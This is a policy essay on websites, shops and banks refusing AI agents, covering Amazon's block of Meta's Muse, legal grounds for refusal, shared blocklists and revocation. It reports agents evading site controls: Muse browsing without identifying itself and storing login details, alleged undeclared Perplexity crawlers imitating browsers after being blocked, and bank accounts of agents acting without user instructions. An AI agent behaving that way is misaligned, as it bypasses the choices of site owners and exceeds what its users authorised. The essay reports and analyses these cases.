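Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon claims evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the judges, and that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the main reason for the August decision would no longer hold.

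### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon didn't need a court order to block Meta's AI agent, Muse. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and when Meta declined, it began blocking the agent on the evening of September 20, 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). A pop-up told users that access by an unauthorised agent broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

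Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said apps that offer to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps that take restaurant orders and online travel agencies that sell airline tickets.

Constantin lists Amazon's more specific complaints:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use its store.
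- Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.
- Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- Muse scrapes data from customers' accounts.
- Muse bypasses Amazon's personalised pages, so it shows people products that ignore their shopping history.

Meta didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block. When it launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords and payment details kept in secure storage without seeing them. That only partly answers the complaint about login details, because Meta still stores them and a break-in could expose many Amazon accounts. Meta later argued that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it, according to Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*.

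Amazon's strongest complaint is that Muse doesn't identify itself. A shop that can't recognise an agent can't set a spending cap for it, investigate its mistakes or tell it apart from a fraudster's software. The complaint about personalised pages is weaker, because a user who sends an agent has chosen not to browse them. Those pages matter to Amazon's business, though. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes outside agents as a danger to Amazon's advertising revenue. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025, so the agents it refuses compete with its own.

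Amazon had already said that it wouldn't admit the Assistant, but still wanted it to identify itself. Under a policy like this, an operator that signs its agent's requests loses access that it might have kept by imitating an ordinary browser. Shops that want agents to use Web Bot Auth need to offer something in return, such as permission to browse.

Amazon seems to object to agents other than Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Users have already reported that xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and the agent from the startup Instinct can't use the store.

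Shopify, unlike Amazon, opened its storefronts to AI agents. The two companies' businesses probably explain much of the difference. Amazon runs a single large store where advertisers pay to reach shoppers. Shopify provides software to many separate shops and earns more when they sell more, whether a person or an agent places the order. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have also agreed to let Meta's Muse shop on their sites.

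### Banks, airlines and listing sites

Refusals spread well beyond Amazon in autumn 2026. The table draws on a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), a *Scoop* article by Mills (2026) that cites bank sources, and AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*.

| Company | What it refuses |
|---|---|
| Yelp | Agents that don't pay for its data licensing programme |
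| Delta Air Lines | Agents that book tickets for users |
| eBay | "Buy-for-me agents", under its user agreement |
| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab | Agents that access customer accounts |
| Morgan Stanley | Other companies' agents on its platforms |
| Cars.com and Amtrak | Some agents that used to work, according to users |

Banks have the most obvious security reasons for refusing agents. An agent typically gets in with a customer's username and password, which most banks forbid customers to share. If the customer has also let it move money, one mistake could empty the account. Mills reports that some banks have seen agents phone call centres or apparently act without instructions from the user. One bank executive described struggling to tell agents apart and to work out whether the customer had authorised an agent or it had got into the account some other way.

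These accounts come mostly from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. But a bank that can't distinguish an authorised agent from an intruder has good reason to be strict, even if intruders are rare.

Most of the banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, which lets an agent see a customer's financial information but not take any action. They already give budgeting apps such as Quicken this kind of access. Several executives told Mills that they need a middle ground because customers will want to use agents. The banks are also planning how to restore customers' access quickly if an agent causes serious trouble.

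Read-only access removes the risk that the agent itself will move money, but a hijacked agent could still leak a customer's balance and transactions. It also prevents customers from using the agent to make payments, such as rent.

Some websites refuse agents by accident. Parvez (2026) explains in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that websites may mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. Users usually can't tell an accidental block from a deliberate one, so the refusals reported at Cars.com and Amtrak could be either. An agreement between a retailer and an operator doesn't prevent such mistakes unless the retailer also changes its anti-bot settings. Neely adds that people may have to solve more CAPTCHAs as websites try harder to detect agents.

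### Legal grounds for a refusal

A website can block an agent without suing. The law matters when the agent's operator gets around the block or the site wants compensation. A site in the US has four main tools.

| Tool | Whom it reaches | What the site has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | The operator | That the operator itself accessed the site's computers without authorisation |
| Contract | Customers, and operators that accepted the terms | That using the agent broke the terms |
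| Tort | The operator | For example, that it induced customers to break their contracts, or that its traffic impaired the site's computers |
| Technical blocking | Any agent the site can recognise | Nothing in advance |

After August, hacking law is a weak tool against agents that run in a user's own browser, at least in the western US. It may still work against an operator whose own servers log in to a site, as in the Power Ventures case.

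Contract claims are more promising because the Ninth Circuit expressly left them available. But a shop's contract is usually with its customer. If Ana breaks Amazon's terms by using Muse, Amazon could close her account and lose her business, or sue her for a loss that it would struggle to measure. Neither option is attractive against millions of customers. To sue Meta for breach, Amazon would have to show that Meta had also accepted the terms.

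Under tort law, a company that knows about a contract and deliberately causes somebody to break it can be liable for the resulting loss. Once Amazon had told Meta that Muse broke the terms Amazon's customers had agreed to, Meta could no longer plausibly say it didn't know. Amazon would still have to prove the loss, and Meta could reply that its users had decided to break the terms themselves.

Websites have also treated unwanted traffic as trespass. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a California federal court ordered a company that compared auction prices to stop crawling eBay. Its crawler made at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the court feared that others would follow. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court decided that unwanted messages were not trespass unless they damaged or impaired the computer system. Such harm would be hard to prove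 against an agent that buys one pair of shoes, because it loads only a few pages, much as a person would.

Technical blocking is faster than any of these, but it works only if the site can recognise the agent. Amazon has used robots.txt to tell two OpenAI bots to stay out, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages to answer people's questions. But EMARKETER notes that this instruction isn't legally binding, so Amazon still has to detect the bots.

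### Limits on refusing

US competition law normally lets a company choose whom it deals with, with narrow exceptions for companies with great market power. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller rival. The Court later described that case as at or near the outer limit of the law. Meta would have difficulty relying on it against Amazon, because Amazon never had a shopping arrangement with Muse. Competitors that agree to refuse the same agent, for example through a blocklist shared by rival shops or banks, would take a greater legal risk than if each decided separately.

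European regulators have been more willing to intervene. AEI reports that the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta over new WhatsApp rules that restrict other companies' AI chatbots. Meta wants Amazon to admit its agent while it limits similar products on WhatsApp.

The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give users, and companies those users authorise, free and continuous access to the data the users provide or generate. A European customer could use this to let an agent read her order history, but it doesn't clearly give her the right to have the agent place orders.

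Open-banking rules go further by limiting a bank's choice to refuse access. In the US, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the Act's definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for them. Whether an AI company counts as one is a separate question. Section 1033 doesn't let an AI agent log in and move money.

Even this access may become more expensive, and a high fee could exclude a small operator as effectively as a block. In August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the rule, was moving ahead with a rewrite that would lift the ban on charging other companies for the data, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Berry (2026) reported in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* that the Trump administration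 was reviewing the proposal at the time.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive covers payments as well as data. If a customer agrees, a licensed company can start a payment from the customer's account, but it must identify itself to the bank each time. The bank can refuse it only for justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. In effect, regulators write the allowlist and banks have to respect it. But somebody running an open-source agent at home won't have a licence to start payments for other people.

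Consumer protection law is less settled. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of that law and lead to litigation. One likely dispute is who pays for an agent's mistake. Under US rules on electronic transfers, if a customer gives another person access to an account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. If courts applied this to AI agents, the customer would bear the loss from any bad transfer made before telling the bank that the agent's authority had been revoked, and the bank might bear the loss from later ones. Banks would then have to act on such notices quickly, which is hard if they can't recognise the agent.

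Accessibility law may help some users. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), a blind customer complained that he couldn't order through the chain's website and app with a screen reader, which turns a page into speech. The Ninth Circuit ruled that US disability law applied to both because they connected customers to Domino's restaurants. An AI agent can do a similar job for somebody who can't use a mouse or read a page. But the law requires the service to be accessible, so a shop could argue that it needn't admit Muse because its site already works with ordinary screen readers.

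### Should a website have to accept an agent?

Websites have good reasons to want the right to refuse agents. They pay for the servers, they often bear the cost of fraud, and customers may blame them when an agent orders the wrong thing. That right also gives them some influence over operators. Yelp can ask for payment, and a bank can insist on safer logins. Neely suggests that some refusals may be a negotiating position and that the right fee would end them.

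Users have a strong claim as well. People have always been able to ask somebody else to do their shopping, and shops rarely ask whom a shopper is buying for. Hendrickson's comparison with food delivery apps is only partly convincing, because a delivery app advertises a restaurant's meals to the public, while Muse visits a shop because a customer asked it to. Similarly, Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* considers it reasonable for websites to block bots that collect pages for training AI models, but treats access on behalf of a user as a different activity.

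Agents could also make markets more competitive. AEI credits Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas with the strongest case for letting agents buy things. They argue that agents could transform commerce if not for technical and other obstacles. An agent can easily compare 50 shops, which helps the buyer but often hurts shops that relied on buyers not looking elsewhere. If every shop can refuse agents, the shops with the worst prices have the most reason to do so.

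A user has a stronger claim to have her agent admitted when it is harder for her to take her business elsewhere. If Amazon refuses Muse, Ana can buy the shoes by hand or send Muse to Walmart, though Amazon's size makes this more than a minor inconvenience. She can't as easily move her mortgage and ten years of savings to a bank that accepts her agent, and the money and financial records are hers. The law therefore has more reason to require access to bank accounts than to shops, even though the security risks are greater with bank accounts. The European approach addresses both access and security by requiring the agent's company to hold a licence and the bank to document its reason for any refusal.

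Shops could keep the right to refuse agents. It would be enough at first to require them to tell any agent that identifies itself whether the refusal is deliberate and what its operator would have to change. The operator could then fix a mistaken block, negotiate over a deliberate one, or tell users that the shop won't accept their order before they start it.

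## How failed revocation and false exclusion would change the agent economy

Shops that refuse agents for identifying themselves give operators a reason to hide their agents' identity. Other mistakes in admitting and removing agents also create incentives. Researchers and courts have documented some of these mistakes, but claims about how people will respond to them are mostly predictions.

| Mistake | Observed | Inferred |
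|---|---|---|
| Shops refuse agents that identify themselves | About a fifth of popular sites refuse a request that names ChatGPT | Operators hide their agents |
| A shared list contains a wrong entry | A false match in a credit report cost a man a car purchase | Honest operators change names or give up |
| Getting onto lists is expensive | Mixed evidence about which agents get in | Users move to large operators |
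| Revocation fails | In a test, half the gateways kept accepting a revoked agent | Shops admit fewer newcomers |

### When hiding pays

An operator has a financial reason to identify its agent only if the business it loses by doing so is worth less than the penalty it expects for hiding. In a hypothetical example, an operator earns $10 for each task its agent completes. Shops admit the agent 50% of the time if it identifies itself and 90% of the time if it imitates an ordinary browser, so the operator earns an average of $5 per attempt by identifying the agent and $9 by hiding it. If each hidden attempt has a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must reach $40 to cancel out the extra $4.

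In general, the penalty has to be at least

v(h − i)/d

where v is the value of the task, h and i are the admission rates for hidden and identified agents, and d is the chance of detection.

| Change to the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $40 |
| Shops detect 20% of hidden attempts | $20 |
| Shops admit 80% of identified agents | $10 |
| Shops admit 90% of identified agents | $0 |
| Shops refuse every identified agent | $90 |

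Shops can therefore discourage hiding by treating identified agents better, which may be easier than catching more hidden ones. Penalties work only on operators with something to lose. An operator with no regular customers can take a new name for a few cents, so a ban costs it far less than $40. A well-known company has more to lose, but Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself suggests that this doesn't always deter hiding.

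Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) provide the best measurement of how much websites penalize agents for identifying themselves honestly, in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. They requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, changing only the name in the User-Agent header. When the header named ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, 21% of sites refused the request and another 5% sent an altered page. Only 0.5% refused when it named the Firefox browser. On most of the affected pages, the different treatment changed what agents told their users.

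Some of those refusals were correct, because the researchers weren't OpenAI and a site could confirm this by checking their network address against OpenAI's published list. To see how much this mattered, they also requested 326 pages through Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses a published address. The real fetcher received 77% of the pages that had been denied to their imitation of it.

If OpenAI's real fetcher did equally well, only about 5% of sites would refuse it. The penalty needed to discourage hiding on a $10 task with a 10% chance of detection would then fall from $20.50 to about $4. These figures suggest that verification removes most of the reward for hiding, though they cover only reading pages, and shops may be stricter about purchases.

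Many operators haven't made it possible to verify their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only seven published both a stable User-Agent name and their network addresses. Six used names like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The index doesn't establish why the six looked like human users, but an agent that runs in its user's own browser looks like one by default.

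### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* alleged that when websites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity reached their pages with undeclared ones that imitated an ordinary browser. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

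Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it and that its own requests came from users' questions, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. Montti reports in Search Engine Journal that Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of failing to distinguish helpful assistants from malicious bots. Techdirt also argued that Cloudflare had confused users' requests with bulk crawling.

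If Cloudflare was right, Perplexity hid its crawlers' identity after websites refused the identified ones, but if Perplexity was right about the traffic, Cloudflare penalised it for somebody else's behaviour. Signatures would only partly settle such a dispute, because an operator can use them to prove that it sent a request but not that an unsigned request came from someone else.

A blocked operator may comply instead of hiding. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT and found that it stopped when a site disallowed access and did not try again under another name.

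Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* argues that agents will identify themselves only if websites don't "indiscriminately" harm them for doing so. Browserbase rents out browsers for agents, so it profits when websites admit them, but the formula supports the argument.

### One wrong entry, many refusals

A shared blocklist can do more harm to each operator it wrongly names than separate lists would, even if its error rate is no higher. Suppose 1,000 shops each keep their own blocklist, and each list wrongly includes 2% of honest operators. If the mistakes are independent, an honest operator loses about 20 shops and can still sell through the other 980. If all the shops use one list with the same error rate, 2% of honest operators lose all 1,000 shops and the rest are unaffected.

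The average number of wrongful refusals is the same, so an individual shop may see no reason to worry. But an operator refused by every shop will probably go out of business, and its users can't avoid the problem by shopping elsewhere. The operator also can't build the record of successful purchases that might persuade somebody to correct the mistake.

Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries, such as CDNs, were responsible for most of the refusals they measured, and that 88% of the refusals of agents' page fetchers didn't appear in the sites' robots.txt files. An operator that read those files in advance wouldn't have known its fetcher would be blocked.

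People can also copy lists without checking each entry. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) combined four sources, including the public list ai.robots.txt, into a list of 63 AI user agents. It included CCBot, whose operator isn't an AI company. Including CCBot made sense for the study because AI companies often use the data it collects. But a website that copied such a list to keep out AI companies would also affect everyone else who uses that data.

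### TransUnion's false matches

Shared lists have caused this kind of harm in finance for years. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies. A salesman then refused to sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife had to buy it.

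The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) explains that TransUnion's software matched Ramirez to a different person on the US Treasury's sanctions list by first and last name alone, without comparing dates of birth. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent a copy that left out the sanctions alert. It told him about the possible match in a separate letter, but did not explain how to dispute it.

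He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of them could sue over the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to other businesses during the seven months the case covered. The other 6,332 had not shown concrete harm. At the reduced award per person, the 1,853 people would receive about $9 million in total.

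TransUnion had already lost a similar case. It had matched Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, to a woman on the sanctions list who was born in 1971. Cortez sued in 2005 and eventually won $150,000. The jury added a handwritten note urging TransUnion to overhaul its practices. A single award of that size was evidently too small to change a nationwide product much. According to Justice Thomas's dissent in the Ramirez case, TransUnion began to require an exact match of names and to call the result a "potential match", but it still didn't compare dates of birth.

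The dispute was over TransUnion matching the wrong people to the sanctions list, not over mistakes in the list itself. Signatures should largely prevent such mismatches with agents, because two operators won't end up with the same private key by chance. But the risk remains if shops identify operators by company name or network address.

The case also shows the value of a law that sets damages in advance. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer can claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving the exact loss, whereas e360 won only three dollars from Spamhaus because it couldn't prove its lost profit. But the Act protects individual consumers, so it probably wouldn't help a company whose agent was wrongly blocked.

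### MATCH, the list of dropped merchants

Shops can end up on a shared list too. An acquirer is a company that handles card payments for merchants. If it drops a merchant for a reason such as fraud or too many chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses), it must add the merchant to MATCH, a database run by Mastercard. Other acquirers have to check MATCH before they take on a merchant. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets the terms:

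| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Time to add a merchant | Five days, usually from the decision to end the relationship |
| Threshold for chargebacks | More than 1.5% of sales transactions, and at least $5,000 in total |
| Length of listing | Five years |
| Time to answer a question about a listing | Seven days |
| Time to answer a removal request | 30 days |
| Grounds for removal | The listing was a mistake, or a merchant listed for breaking card-data security rules now complies |

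The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, calls the reasons for removal "extremely limited". A merchant that gets its chargebacks under control in the first year still stays on the list for another four. The $5,000 minimum does protect very small merchants from being listed over one or two bad orders, and lists of agents could include a similar minimum.

MATCH is officially a warning, and an acquirer may still accept a listed merchant. The acquirer also has to decide whether the match is correct. MATCH compares the names, addresses and phone numbers of businesses and their owners, and checks for names that sound alike, such as "Lee" and "Leigh". This helps acquirers catch dishonest owners who open a new business, but it increases the risk of matching the wrong person.

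If a registry of agents matches only exact keys, it will rarely confuse two operators, but a fraudster can escape by generating a new key. If it also matches owners and addresses, it will catch more returning fraudsters but also block more innocent people.

The process for correcting a MATCH listing is weak. A merchant that considers its listing a mistake normally needs the acquirer that listed it to tell Mastercard so, which means persuading the company that dropped it. Under a privacy notice from Mastercard (2025), people in some countries can email Mastercard about their personal data, but Californians have to go back to the financial institution that maintains the record.

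The penalties also encourage acquirers to list merchants when in doubt. An acquirer that fails to list a merchant faces a penalty and may lose a dispute with the next acquirer that takes the merchant on, while one that enters wrong data risks a penalty only if it doesn't correct the data within a "reasonable" time. Mastercard does forbid acquirers to threaten merchants with a listing to collect money over minor matters, which suggests it recognises the temptation to do so.

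### Does strict admission favour large operators?

Many of the costs of getting onto an allowlist don't depend on how much an agent buys. If applications, audits and correspondence cost $5,000 a year, an operator whose agent makes 10 million purchases a year pays a twentieth of a cent per purchase, while one whose agent makes 50 pays $100 per purchase. A large operator can also negotiate with individual retailers, as Meta has done for Muse, but few retailers would negotiate with somebody who runs an agent at home.

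Strict admission would therefore probably push users towards large operators. Techdirt makes a broader argument, predicting that restrictions on AI companies will give the largest technology companies even more power. It also points out that whoever collects payments between websites and AI companies tends to do well, even if most websites earn very little.

The access data don't clearly support this prediction. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 18% to 28% of sites refused requests that used the names of well-known AI agents and crawlers, but only 5.7% refused an unknown bot. That is close to the rough 5% estimate for a large company's verified fetcher. A well-known name seems to hurt an agent that can't prove its identity, and proving it may do little more than remove that disadvantage.

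But the unknown bot didn't call itself an AI agent, and it only read pages. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to shopping. The researchers visited 555 merchants' websites with a bot and an automated browser that openly named their small company's project. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites, or 18.9%. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. When the researchers looked more closely at four large merchants, three refused both tools at the pages with the offers.

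This is probably a better guide to what a small, honest shopping agent would face. But the researchers didn't send a large operator's agent to the same sites, so their results can't show that size made the difference. A better test would send signed requests from large and small operators to the same checkouts.

The best argument that admission needn't favour large companies is that credentials can be cheap and automatic. If shops accepted a published key as identification, a household could meet the same standard as Meta at almost no cost.

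Automatic credentials lower the cost of identification, but shops will also want a record of good behaviour, which large operators build faster, just as large email senders do. A small spending allowance for newcomers could reduce that advantage.

Concentration would also make revocation harder. If most users relied on two or three operators, a shop that removed one would lose a large share of its agent customers, so it would have the same reason to delay that browser makers had with Symantec.

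### Does weak revocation make admission stricter?

A shop takes less risk on a new agent if it can cut the agent off quickly. Suppose a new operator's agents would bring the shop $500 in profit a year, but there is a 1% chance that an attacker takes control of them. Each fraudulent order costs the shop $200. In the earlier token example, an agent made 300 more purchases after a revocation when no notices were sent, and 17 when notices reached most sites. If all of those orders went to this shop, its expected loss would be $600 without notices and $34 with them. If the shop couldn't rely on notices, it would refuse the operator because the expected loss exceeds the profit, even though there is a 99% chance that nothing would go wrong.

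Friedman and Resnick's model supports this argument, because honest newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first only when cheats can return under new names. Browserbase's proposal to trust agents first and restrict them after abuse also works only if the restriction is effective.

But web browsers are a major counterexample. Certificate revocation worked badly for years, yet browser makers didn't respond by accepting fewer websites. Blocking honest sites would have annoyed their own users, while the harm from a stolen key mostly fell on other people.

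Shops also have cheaper options than refusing an agent. If the shop in the example limited a new operator to five orders until it knew the payments were good, its expected loss would be only $10, even without revocation. A shoe shop can also cancel a suspicious order before it ships. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend cancellation periods for high-value commitments between agents, though they warn that people can reverse deals only at human speed. Neither option helps much with a gift card the buyer can spend within seconds, or with a bank transfer.

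Shops may not know that revocation is failing, as the 16-server experiment showed. A shop that doesn't know would keep admitting agents until it suffered a large loss, and might then block far too many. If a bank or the agent's user bears the loss, the shop has little reason to tighten admission.

Reliable revocation could cause false exclusion. When it is easy to cut an agent off everywhere, people will be tempted to do so on weak evidence. The penalties in the MATCH rules already push acquirers in that direction.

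Weak revocation probably leads to stricter admission where a shop bears the loss, can't undo the transaction and can't limit its size. For ordinary shopping, caps and cancellations should prevent most of the effect. Executives at the banks that refuse agents mainly complained that they couldn't recognise authorised ones, so those refusals don't clearly show the effect of weak revocation, even though transfers are hard to reverse. A direct test would compare how many new agents similar shops admit with and without a reliable source of revocation notices.

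### Which remedies reduce which errors

Most remedies for bad listings reduce false exclusion, and some of them increase false admission.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | False exclusion, because the operator can respond sooner | Tells a fraudster when to change names |
| Reasons | False exclusion, because the operator can fix the problem | Detailed reasons can help fraudsters avoid detection |
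| Expiry of listings | False exclusion from old or mistaken entries | Readmits some real offenders |
| Appeal | False exclusion from mistaken entries | Takes time and needs an independent reviewer |
| Liability for wrong entries | False exclusion, because list-makers check more carefully | List-makers may leave out real offenders |
| Cancellation period | Losses from false admission and failed revocation | Delays honest orders |

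Notice is useful only if it comes with a way to respond, which TransUnion's letter to Ramirez didn't explain. MATCH does better, since an acquirer must tell a merchant why it was listed and who listed it. MATCH also alerts acquirers if a merchant they asked about in the past year is later added to the list. A registry of agents could send shops the same kind of alert when it revokes an agent or corrects a record.

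Expiry can help more than an appeal. Suppose an appeal corrects 80% of wrong entries after 30 days, and the rest stay until they expire. An honest operator's average time on the list would be:

| Length of listing | Without appeal | With appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1,825 days | 389 days |
| One year | 365 days | 97 days |

A one-year listing with no appeal does slightly less harm to honest operators than a five-year listing with a fairly good appeal process. A shorter listing also lets real offenders return sooner, but this hardly matters if the list identifies them only by a key or domain, because most fraudsters will have abandoned it by then. Long listings of keys or domains mainly harm honest operators, who have a reason to keep their names. Long listings make more sense when a list identifies owners who can't easily change their identity, as MATCH does.

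Liability has to be large enough to matter and must work in both directions. Suppose a list-maker pays W for each wrong entry and O for each offender it leaves out. If it thinks there is a probability p that an operator is an offender, it saves money by listing the operator when

p > W/(W + O)

If a wrong entry and a missed offender cost a list-maker the same amount, it lists operators that are more likely than not to be offenders. If wrong entries cost it nothing, it lists anyone it has the slightest reason to suspect. If only wrong entries cost it money, it has no financial reason to list anyone. A wrong entry has to cost nine times as much as a missed offender for the list-maker to wait until it is 90% sure before listing an operator.

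If list-makers owed operators a fixed payment for each wrong entry, operators would not have to prove their lost sales. But the payments could drive away small or non-profit list-makers and leave the job to a few large companies. Waiving the payment when a list-maker corrects a mistake within a week of a complaint could reduce that risk. It would also give list-makers a reason to answer small operators, who otherwise have little influence over them.
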